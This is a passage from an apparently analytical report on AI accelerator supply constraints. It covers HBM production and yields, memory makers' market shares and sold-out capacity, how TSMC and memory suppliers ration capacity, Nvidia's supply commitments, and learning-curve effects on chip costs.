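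Buying from several substrate makers helps with supply but makes production harder. He said that different suppliers' substrates vary in stiffness and in how they respond to heat. One supplier's substrate may warp differently in an oven set for another's, so engineers have to adjust the process for each. To catch such problems sooner, TSMC plans to publish its production conditions six quarters before a new package enters mass production and to fix the test limits a year before. An entrant planning to start volume production in early 2029 would therefore need to be working with TSMC and at least two substrate makers by the second half of 2027.

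## High-bandwidth memory

TSMC's Jun He named substrates and memory as the main bottlenecks. A designer that wants ten times as many accelerators has to get ten times as many HBM stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, or put less memory in each accelerator.

### What HBM does for an accelerator

To produce each word of an answer, an accelerator typically reads most of the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes. A DDR5 module, the ordinary memory in a server, delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, so eight of them could supply the whole model four times a second. A stack of HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, delivers up to 1.2 terabytes a second, so eight stacks could supply it almost 100 times a second.

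HBM is faster than DDR5 mainly because it sends data over more wires, 1,024 for an HBM3E stack compared with 64 for a DDR5 module. A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires per processor, so the stacks sit on an interposer a few millimetres from the processor. The short distance also saves energy.

HBM4, the next generation, went into volume production in 2026 and has 2,048 data wires per stack. Samsung's version carries 11.7 gigabits per second on each wire, compared with 9.6 for the fastest HBM3E, according to Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Each Samsung HBM4 stack can therefore transfer about 3 terabytes per second.

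### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

An HBM stack begins as wafers of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The manufacturer gives each die thousands of through-silicon vias, like those in a CoWoS interposer, to carry data and power up and down the stack.

After testing the dies, the manufacturer fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the back of the wafer until the vias show. The wafer starts about 775 micrometres thick, and a die in a 12-layer stack ends up at around 30 to 40. Dies this thin bend and crack easily, but they are needed to keep the whole stack about as tall as the processor beside it, so that one flat cooling plate can touch both.

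A machine then stacks the dies on a base die, which exchanges data with the processor and contains test circuits. Samsung and Micron place a thin film between the layers and press and heat each die as they add it, which melts the solder and makes the film fill the gap. SK Hynix melts all the solder joints at once and then fills the gaps with liquid moulding compound. Pressing each layer helps keep the dies flat, while SK Hynix's method is quicker and its compound carries heat away better. According to Park and Kwon (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망*, SK Hynix is also developing hybrid bonding for HBM5, which follows HBM4 and HBM4E. Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps, leaving more room for layers.

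Finally, the manufacturer moulds the stacks, saws them apart, tests them hot and at full speed, and ships them to TSMC or another packager.

### Twelve layers at 99% each

Yields multiply in a stack as they do in a package. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of being good and well bonded, about 89% of stacks work.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
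| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

A bad layer usually ruins the whole stack, so a maker with an 89% yield has to start 113 stacks to finish 100. The table leaves out failures in the base die and the moulding. It also leaves out repairs, which raise the yield by replacing faulty parts with built-in spare vias and rows of memory cells.

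SK Hynix said in October 2026 that its HBM4 yield had beaten the planned level and that it had raised its target (Kwon and Park, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). It gave no percentage, so an outsider cannot tell which row of the table applies.

Some customers have responded to the shortage by asking for stacks of eight layers instead of 12. With 1,200 DRAM dies, a maker can build 100 stacks of 12 or 150 stacks of eight, and the shorter stacks also yield better. A stack's speed depends on its data wires, not its height, so an accelerator with eight short stacks can read its memory as fast as one with eight taller stacks, but it has less memory. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports SK Hynix's view that higher-capacity dies will make up much of the difference. Twelve 3-gigabyte HBM4 dies hold 36 gigabytes, and eight 4-gigabyte HBM4E dies hold 32. But making 50% more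 stacks also takes 50% more base dies and more work on the stacking lines.

### Why HBM leaves less memory for phones

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same process. One reason is that an HBM die is larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, because the vias and the circuits for its many data wires take up space. Manufacturers also lose good dies when a stack fails.

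TrendForce estimated that month that HBM dies were 35% to 45% larger than comparable DDR5 dies and that HBM's yield was 20% to 30% lower. Dividing the relative die area by the relative yield gives a ratio of 1.7 to 2.1, well below Micron's three. Micron knows its own production better than an outside analyst does, but it was new to HBM3E at the time and may have had lower yields than its rivals. Either ratio could apply to a particular maker, and the ratio may rise with later generations. Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, and says both changes will limit supply (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

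At Micron's three-to-one ratio, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Blackwell B300 use wafers that could have produced 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each. The hypothetical entrant that wants 500,000 accelerators a year would displace enough ordinary memory for about 37 million phones a year.

The entrant would also need about six times as many memory wafers as processor wafers. If each DRAM die covers 1.2 square centimetres, about 500 fit on a wafer. If 60% of them end up in working stacks, one wafer gives 25 stacks of 12 layers. The entrant needs 340,000 stacks a month, or almost 14,000 DRAM wafers, compared with 2,300 processor wafers. When OpenAI signed letters of intent with Korean memory makers in October 2025, it spoke of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. SK Hynix described this as more than twice the world's HBM capacity, according to The Korea Times'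 *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Capacity was therefore below 450,000 wafers a month, and the entrant would have needed at least 3% of it. The earlier estimate, based on the value of HBM sales, was 3% to 5%.

HBM is only one cause of the shortage of ordinary memory. AI data centres also use large amounts of it, because the software agents that run on accelerators need conventional processors for much of their work. Data centres used to have four GPUs for every conventional processor and now have about two, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in ifeng's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Each conventional processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

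Phone and PC makers get the memory that is left. Micron's client business, which sells memory for consumer devices, was the company's only unit whose shipments fell in a recent quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. SK Hynix expects shipments of PCs and phones to fall because memory is expensive and hard to get.

### When ordinary memory pays better

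Counterpoint puts worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at almost five times its level a year earlier, although bits shipped grew only about 4%. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI used the same price per gigabyte for HBM in its estimate of Blackwell's cost.

If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for about $46 per gigabyte to bring in as much revenue per wafer as DRAM at $15. At that price, the HBM for 500,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each would cost the entrant $6.7 billion a year instead of $2.2 billion.

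HBM prices may never rise that far, since DRAM prices can fall quickly and makers want to keep their AI customers. But HBM prices are moving in that direction. SK Hynix has settled its 2027 HBM prices with its main customers and expects the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow considerably. An entrant that bases its product's price on what HBM cost in 2025 could therefore set it far too low.

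Micron's ratio also limits how much HBM the industry can gain by converting ordinary lines. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* (Kwon, 2026) reports estimates by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. If Micron still had its second-quarter share of 18%, the three companies sold about $20 billion. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (Park, 2026) reports TrendForce's figure of $192.6 billion for all DRAM, so HBM brought in about a tenth of the revenue. If it also made up a tenth of the bits, it took a quarter of the wafers at Micron's ratio. Converting every other DRAM wafer to HBM would then raise HBM output only fourfold, and would leave no memory for phones, PCs or the servers that house the accelerators.

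### Three makers and their shares

SK Hynix led the HBM market through the first years of the AI boom, but Samsung has been gaining quickly. These are Counterpoint's estimates of each maker's share of HBM revenue:

| Maker | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | about 21% | 21% | 18% |

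Bernstein's figures would put Samsung ahead in the third quarter of 2026. Bernstein estimated them from export statistics for the Korean regions where each company produces HBM, and a shipment that leaves a few days late can move revenue from one quarter to the next. Samsung's own account gives some support to the idea that it has caught up. The company believes it met its goal in the third quarter of matching its HBM share to its share of all DRAM, about 38%. For 2027, the bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of HBM bits and SK Hynix 39%.

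The change in market leader matters less to an entrant than the fact that there are still only three makers. Chinese companies also make some HBM, but it goes mainly into the separate supply chain that Huawei uses.

### Sold out until when?

Samsung said on 29 October 2026 that it had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027 and that customers were still asking for more. A day earlier, SK Hynix had described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. That description counts both signed contracts and demand still under negotiation. The contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and much of the rest consists of sales the company expects but has not yet signed.

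Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026) cites unnamed industry sources who said makers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by early August 2026. Buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they wanted, according to Bao's summary, *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*. An entrant that began asking for 2027 supply that autumn was probably too late, unless a larger customer gave up part of its share.

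SK Hynix also says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some of that demand may be inflated, since customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much or to place the same request with all three makers. Deposits in long-term contracts discourage this, but requests without a contract require no deposit.

The makers disagree about how long the shortage will last. Samsung, citing market researchers, expects it to continue in 2028, while SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030 (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). A year earlier, SK Hynix had expected HBM to stay tight only through 2027 (asiae.co.kr). Memory makers benefit from such warnings because worried buyers sign longer contracts at higher prices. Investors were less sure the shortage would last, and SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about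 half from their mid-2026 peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow (Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A sharp fall in AI spending would probably end the shortage sooner than any new factory could.

### When new clean rooms open

SK Hynix expects M15X, its newest plant in Cheongju, South Korea, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and to make mostly HBM4. Its next large addition is the first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, where it plans to raise output in 2027. Another plant, M17 in Cheongju, will follow. Counterpoint expects most of the industry's major new fabs to start production only in 2028.

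A clean room that opens in mid-2027 is unlikely to add much HBM before 2028. TSMC's second Arizona fab needs nine to eleven months between moving machines in and starting volume production. A memory fab might be quicker, especially if it copies a plant nearby, but its first wafers still take months to process and then have to be stacked and tested. The customer may also want to test stacks from the new site before accepting them.

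SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of the buildings at Yongin and M17, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and order machines as demand becomes clearer. This makes sense because the building is the cheaper part of a fab. The company can leave a building empty until it has customers, though it would then take perhaps a year to go from deciding to add capacity to selling the memory. Memory makers have good reason to be careful because they lost heavily in past gluts.

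Dong reports that SK Hynix expects the industry to be able to supply about 25% more DRAM in 2027. At that rate, total DRAM output would take about ten years to rise tenfold. HBM output can grow faster for a time by taking a larger share of DRAM wafers, and newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. But SK Hynix warned that finer processes now add fewer bits than they used to, and that building more fabs does not automatically increase supply.

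### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia

Before an accelerator maker buys HBM in volume, it tests samples in a process called qualification. It first checks the memory stack alone for speed, power, heat and errors. Its packager then joins the stack to a processor, and engineers run both for long periods at high temperature, because a stack that works on a test bench can fail next to a hot processor. If the supplier changes the design to fix a fault, the accelerator maker has to repeat many of the tests.

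Samsung has long been one of the world's largest DRAM makers, usually the largest. In February 2024 it announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack and planned to begin volume production by mid-year. In May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had failed Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. When Samsung published its third-quarter results in October, it was still struggling to increase HBM3E supply to Nvidia, and Evertiq noted more reports of setbacks. In January 2025 Jensen Huang said that Samsung would have to engineer a new design.

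Samsung did not say until 30 October 2025 that it was supplying HBM3E to its major customers, including Nvidia (Financial News' *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (2025)). That was 20 months after it announced the 12-layer product and about 16 months after the planned start of volume production. Some of the delay came from starting with an older DRAM process, the fourth generation of the 10-nanometre class (1a), while its rivals used the fifth (1b).

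The delay was expensive for Samsung, which had 15% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025, compared with SK Hynix's 64%. On Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market that year, every ten percentage points of share were worth almost $900 million a quarter. Samsung recovered quickly once sales to large customers picked up. Its HBM volume rose by around 85% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025).

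For HBM4, Samsung skipped a generation and used the newest process, 1c, although new processes usually start with low yields. It began commercial shipments in February 2026. SK Hynix had qualified earlier generations smoothly but had trouble with HBM4. In October 2025, it promised to begin shipping HBM4 that quarter (StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix*). In June 2026, TrendForce reported that problems with the timing of data signals had delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, and that SK Hynix had moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM. In July, SK Hynix acknowledged only that some high-value products would ship later than planned. It later confirmed that volume production of HBM4 had begun in the third quarter.

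Neither company was short of money, engineers or DRAM experience. Nvidia could wait for Samsung because SK Hynix and Micron were already supplying it. An entrant that has qualified only one maker's stacks could be left with finished processors and no source of memory for a year or more. Qualifying a second maker avoids this, but it takes engineers from both the entrant and the memory maker, and a maker with twice as many requests as it can fill has little reason to assign engineers to a small customer.

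### The base die becomes a logic chip

Through HBM3E, memory makers produced the base die on their own DRAM lines. HBM4 has twice as many data wires and runs faster, and DRAM processes are poorly suited to fast logic circuits. Samsung therefore makes its HBM4 base die on its foundry's 4nm process, and TSMC makes SK Hynix's. Micron kept base die production in-house for HBM4 but chose TSMC for HBM4E.

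This ties memory supply to foundry supply. If each base die covers about 1.2 square centimetres and 90% of them work, the entrant's 340,000 stacks a month need about 750 logic wafers, a third as many as its processors need. Base dies can usually be made on an older node than the processor, which avoids the worst shortages. Samsung's arrangement uses a busier node, though, and the company expects demand for its foundry processes at 8nm and below to exceed capacity in 2027.

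Buyers can also ask for a custom base die that includes the customer's own circuits. For example, the designer can move the memory controllers, which manage traffic to and from the stacks, off the processor. This makes room for more computing cores on a die already close to the reticle limit. SK Hynix says it is working on custom HBM with major customers.

A custom part makes the supply chain longer. The entrant and the memory maker first agree on how the DRAM and the base die will connect. A foundry then makes the base dies and sends them to the memory maker, which stacks DRAM on top and sends the finished stacks to the packager. The smallest-input rule applies inside the stack too, so a shortage of base dies leaves DRAM unused. If the entrant finds a fault in the base die, the foundry must make new masks and wafers, the memory maker must build new stacks, and qualification must start again,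 which could easily take more than half a year.

A custom base die also makes it harder for the entrant to switch suppliers. Standard HBM4 stacks from the three makers follow a common specification, so a processor designed for one can, with testing, use another. A custom base die has to match one maker's DRAM, so adding a second supplier requires a second design, tape-out and qualification. Samsung can supply the DRAM, the base die and the stacking, which leaves fewer handovers that could go wrong but makes the entrant dependent on one company for all three. For a first product, the standard part is probably the better choice, because a small buyer gains more from being able to buy from any of the three makers than from a few extra cores.

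## How suppliers divide scarce capacity among customers

SK Hynix has more than twice as many requests for HBM as it can fill, and TSMC also has too little 3nm wafer and packaging capacity to meet demand. Both companies must turn some customers away or give them less than they want, and neither simply sells to the highest bidder.

### Why price alone doesn't decide

A 4nm wafer costs about $18,500 and holds enough good dies for about 18 Blackwell B200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200 in its GB200 systems, so the B200s from one wafer bring in roughly $600,000 to $750,000. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, each accelerator would cost about $1,000 more to make, and Nvidia would almost certainly still want every wafer it could get.

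TSMC's price increases have been far smaller than that, probably because it will need its other customers later. Phone processors are small enough to yield well on an immature process, so phone makers are usually among the first to buy wafers on a new node. They would also keep buying if AI spending fell. A very large price rise could push them towards Samsung or Intel.

A fab that TSMC starts now might be running in 2028, so TSMC has to judge how reliable a customer's orders will be then. A high bid for one batch today is a poor guide to those orders.

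Nvidia rations its own products too. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reported in August that Nvidia could meet only about 70% of customers' demand. Nvidia has not raised prices enough to bring demand down to supply.

Suppliers rely more on price to allocate ordinary DRAM than to allocate HBM. DRAM prices have risen steeply during the shortage. HBM makers agree on volumes with their main customers long before delivery, and price is only one of the terms.

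### What suppliers ask for

Planning starts with a customer's forecast of how many wafers or memory stacks it will need. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says customers work with the company well in advance to plan capacity. Customers can easily inflate a forecast, so TSMC looks for other evidence. It can compare an established customer's past forecasts with what that customer bought. An entrant has no such history, and its first forecast may be for a chip that doesn't exist yet.

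Support from a large buyer can make up for some of this. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, according to Longport. An entrant's forecast would be much more believable if its future customer made such a request.

In a multi-year contract, the supplier reserves a certain volume and the customer agrees to buy it. SK Hynix has spoken of five-year agreements with about ten customers. Such a commitment is risky for a start-up, which may not know which memory its second chip will use and could fail before the contract ends.

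A purchase commitment obliges the customer to pay for parts even if it no longer wants them. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, an accelerator designed for China. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and parts it had agreed to buy. Nvidia could absorb the charge, and it earned $26.4 billion in the following quarter, but the charge was more than five times the $800 million in funding that the accelerator start-up Etched announced in June 2026.

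Customers who prepay give the supplier cash that it can spend on machines before it delivers anything. Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements in October 2025, according to a summary of its quarterly report, *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*. An entrant with no sales must raise such money from investors or persuade a customer to pay early.

Some customers also help pay for new factories. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia was committing billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical components, with the extra output due from 2027 through 2028.

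Nvidia says that the substrate maker Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times under an agreement between the two companies. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the additional capacity ready in the third quarter of 2028. An entrant could not order from the new production lines unless Nvidia gave up part of its share. The agreement may still help other buyers a little if Kinsus would not otherwise have built the lines and Nvidia moves some orders to them from elsewhere.

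Suppliers also value long relationships because they have seen whether those customers' chips reach production and whether the customers take what they order. An entrant can hire engineers and managers whom TSMC already trusts, but hiring them does not give it a production record.

### Nvidia's $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments rose almost eightfold in a year.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Added in the quarter |
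|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | – |
| January 2026 | $95 billion | $45 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $24 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion |

The January figure comes from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* and the October 2026 figure from Shilov. The categories may differ slightly between reports, but that could not explain an increase this large. Commitments were slightly less than quarterly revenue in October 2025 and more than three times quarterly revenue a year later.

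Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said most of the July increase in the company's supply commitments was for memory, according to Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27* (2026). Jeong's *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

Nvidia (2026) expected $92 billion of the $279 billion to fall due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and about $12 billion later. Everything it sold in the first half of fiscal 2027 cost it $44.5 billion, or $89 billion at an annual rate. It had therefore promised suppliers about that much for each of fiscal 2028 and 2029, before the October increase.

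The total overstates what Nvidia would have to pay in a downturn. Some agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets, and Nvidia can sometimes cancel, reschedule or change its plans before it places firm orders, though it may incur costs. A start-up probably couldn't get such flexible terms during a shortage.

Nvidia's commitments are nearly 490 times the $800 million that Etched announced and about 760 times the 2025 revenue of Cerebras, which has been selling accelerators for years. But an entrant needs far fewer parts than Nvidia, so a fairer test is whether it could afford the parts for its own product.

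Dies, memory and packaging for the hypothetical entrant's 500,000 accelerators a year would cost about $2.6 billion a year at 2025 memory prices. If its suppliers wanted a 20% deposit on two years' supply, the entrant would need about $1 billion before selling any of those accelerators. At 50,000 accelerators a year, the deposit would be about $100 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore pay for its first production run, but would struggle to pay for a tenfold increase without large customers or much more investment.

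### How an entrant can get a place

An entrant can hire a design partner that already buys a lot from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, manages the supply chain and places the orders with TSMC. Google then buys the finished chips from Broadcom. An entrant with a similar arrangement would benefit from Broadcom's order history and its contacts with packaging and memory suppliers. Marvell does design work for Amazon, but the contract determines how much of the buying a partner does.

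The entrant pays for this through the partner's profit margin and competes with the partner's other customers. Broadcom, for example, has to divide its capacity among Google, OpenAI and others. A partner also can't guarantee supply, as Google's shortage of materials in 2026 showed.

A supplier can also invest in an entrant. In June, Etched disclosed that its backers included VentureTech Alliance, a venture capital firm with a strategic partnership with TSMC (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*). SK Hynix invested soon afterwards (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). Etched was then valued at $10.3 billion, about twice its valuation in December 2025.

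These investments give Etched something most start-ups lack, a memory maker that owns shares in it and so gains if it succeeds. SK Hynix also has a reason to help Etched's engineers test SK Hynix's memory early. But owning shares does not commit SK Hynix to supplying Etched. If it had to choose between a large order from Nvidia and a small one from Etched, the profit on the Nvidia order could easily outweigh any gain in the value of its Etched shares.

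A customer with a large budget can help a new entrant by guaranteeing demand. Etched says it has signed $1 billion in sales contracts, which it can show to suppliers as evidence that customers want its chips. But a signed contract alone doesn't provide cash for a deposit, so the most useful customer is one that pays in advance. Buyers do this for products they trust. Nvidia, for example, received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027.

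Entrants also have to compete with Nvidia for those customers. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments connected with OpenAI's leases at a data-centre site in Ohio. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Few entrants could offer a customer a comparable guarantee. OpenAI can still buy other accelerators for other sites, and it has a large contract with Cerebras.

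An entrant can also avoid the most crowded suppliers by using a 5nm process, having an OSAT package its chips, or moving to Samsung or Intel. Chips made on an older node usually perform worse at the same power. Samsung's weaker yields on large dies could cancel much of the benefit of a shorter queue, and its newer processes are filling up too. An entrant has to choose early, because moving a finished design to another foundry requires redoing much of the layout and making new masks.

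### How Amazon got more 3nm wafers

TSMC changes how it divides capacity among its customers. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, got more 3nm wafers in 2026 after sending TSMC more designs. Chen's supply-chain sources said in September that TSMC had adjusted its allocation as orders from major customers changed.

Extra tape-outs are better evidence of future orders than a forecast. By tape-out, the customer has spent heavily on fitting its design to one TSMC process and is about to pay for masks. It can't quickly take the chip elsewhere, so TSMC can be fairly confident that orders will follow if the chip works. An entrant can also show demand this way, although a start-up may have only one design and the money for one set of masks.

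Amazon also had a long relationship with TSMC. Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara, now a vice-president at Amazon's cloud business, says TSMC was an early investor in Annapurna, which has been developing chips since 2011. Bshara told the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (*獨家／「沒魏哲家活不下去」*) that no other cloud company could claim this, and that TSMC remained Amazon's first choice even with capacity so tight. The history is encouraging for Etched, but Annapurna took more than a decade, most of it as part of Amazon, to reach its present position. Many other start-ups with well-connected investors never became large customers.

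The extra capacity has not ended Amazon's shortage. In December, Morgan Stanley cut its 2027 forecast for Trainium3, Amazon's current accelerator, from 2.38 million units to 2 million, according to *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026). That would be only 18% more than in 2026. The bank cited shortages of components and data-centre infrastructure, and Amazon's chip chief, Peter DeSantis, has named TSMC's capacity as a key constraint. Some of the added 3nm wafers may be for other Annapurna chips, or the increase may have been small.

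TSMC's capacity also seems to have influenced Amazon's decision to start selling its own AI chips. The headline of *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Joseph Chen, 2026) lists it as a reason. This may be because outside customers would let Amazon place larger orders and so ask for a larger share of TSMC's output.

### Incumbents or a wider range of customers?

Suppliers have good reasons to prefer incumbents. A new design needs masks, test runs and engineers' time whether the customer wants 2,300 wafers a month or 23,000, so a large order spreads those costs over more wafers. A large customer is also more likely to survive a failed product and pay what it owes. There is strong evidence that suppliers do prefer incumbents, since Nvidia and Apple kept most of TSMC's advanced capacity even after the September change, and Nvidia has a long-term claim on memory and substrates that other buyers also want.

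Relying on one customer is risky for a supplier. Nvidia used well over half of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025. A customer that large can press hard for lower prices, and another fault like the one in its Blackwell chips in 2024 could leave much of a supplier's output without a buyer for months. Suppliers therefore have a reason to help other customers grow. TSMC gave Annapurna more wafers while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, and SK Hynix invested in Etched while it was turning away orders for memory.

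The examples suggest that suppliers prefer several large customers to many small ones. Amazon is one of the world's largest companies, and the capacity it gained is little help to a start-up. SK Hynix's investment is better evidence that suppliers will support a small entrant, but it shows only that the company was willing to buy shares.

An entrant's small size can help it at first. Making 50,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators a year takes about 0.2% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so TSMC could supply it without any other customer losing much. At ten times that output, TSMC would have to take a noticeable number of wafers from other customers or add capacity. By then the entrant would have a production record and could ask for part of a line that TSMC had not yet built or promised to anyone. It would need to ask early, since Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers already extend into 2029 and beyond.

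## The learning curve

Manufacturers usually improve with practice, which economists call learning by doing. An entrant that wins a larger share of its suppliers' capacity can therefore expect its chips to get cheaper as it makes more of them. Nvidia has had far more practice than any entrant, so an entrant needs to know how much of that experience it can share through suppliers they both use and how much it must gain for itself.

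### Wright's law

In 1936 Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, observed that aircraft cost less to build as the total number built went up. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) credits that study with the formula now known as Wright's law:

C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The fraction by which it falls, 1 − 2^(−b), is called the learning rate. If b is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%.

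A tenfold increase in x is 3.32 doublings (2^3.32 ≈ 10). At a 20% learning rate, the cost falls to 0.8^3.32, or about 48% of its starting level. The table gives the remaining cost at other learning rates.

| Learning rate | After one doubling | After a tenfold increase | After a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 84% | 71% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 48% | 23% |
| 28% | 72% | 34% | 11% |

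The x in the formula counts every unit ever made, so raising annual output tenfold doesn't immediately raise x tenfold. Suppose the hypothetical entrant has made 50,000 accelerators a year for four years and then moves to 500,000. After one year at the higher rate, its total has risen from 200,000 to 700,000, which is 3.5 times as many, and at a 20% learning rate its unit cost has fallen by about a third. It needs 3.6 years at the higher rate to reach ten times the original total. The next tenfold increase would take another 36 years if output stayed at 500,000 a year.

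The difference shrinks if output keeps growing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when annual output grows at a roughly steady rate, cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. A company that doubles production every year therefore also doubles its cumulative output every year.

### What engineers learn in a fab

Much of the learning in a fab concerns yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new memory chip's early output may be unusable, and that this share can fall below 10% with experience. Raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a good chip by 89%, about the same reduction as almost ten doublings of cumulative output at a 20% learning rate.

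Engineers find the causes of defects by looking for patterns. They inspect wafers between steps, test the finished dies and map the failures. A fault that recurs in the same place in every exposure, for example, suggests a flawed mask. They then compare wafers that passed through different machines. To test a remedy, they change one setting for half the wafers in a batch and leave the other half alone.

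Engineers also tune the machines. A fab has many copies of each type, and no two behave identically, so engineers adjust the copies until they match and correct them as parts wear. Better maintenance raises uptime, the share of time a machine can work. If the busiest group of machines in a fab runs 80% of the time instead of 70%, the fab can make up to 14% more wafers with the same equipment.

A shorter cycle time speeds up all the other learning. An engineer who waits for finished wafers before each attempt gets fewer than four attempts a year when the fab takes 14 weeks, and five when it takes ten. Engineers partly avoid this limit by running many experiments at once and testing a few steps without making a whole chip.

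*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that the learning curve comes from deliberate work on yield and cost, not just from processing more wafers. It also finds that some knowledge is lost when a company moves a process from development to manufacturing, and that performance is better if the two sites are close together and use the same equipment. New processes slow the learning on older ones because they draw away engineers.

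Intel's recent experience fits that account. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that in early 2025 the company tried to improve performance and yield on its 18A process at the same time. It later focused on stabilising performance first and then on raising yield month by month, according to TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026).

Yield learning can also reduce costs only so far. An 8 square centimetre die with no spare cores yields about 49% at a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, so even a perfect process could only halve its cost. Further savings have to come from cheaper wafers, better use of the machines or a new design.

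### How fast defects fall on a new node

TSMC's 2025 comparison of its processes runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. According to Tom's Hardware, defect density dropped significantly on every process as production increased. It fell fastest early on at 5nm and more gradually at 7nm. The 2nm process started with more defects than 5nm but improved sharply.

Accelerators gain more from falling defect density than small chips do. If the density falls from 0.4 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield of a 1 square centimetre phone processor rises from 69% to 82%, while the yield of an 8 square centimetre accelerator die rises from 11% to 28%. Halving the density again, to 0.1, raises the accelerator's yield to 49%. An entrant that launches on a new node a year late may therefore get several times as many good dies per wafer as it would have at the start.

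In late 2025, Intel said that yields on a new process improve by an industry average of about 7% a month (Overclock3D, *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*). In May 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields on Intel's 18A process were rising by 7% to 8% a month (TrendForce, *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected*, 2026). By November, the yield had reached 70% (Shilov, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, 2026).

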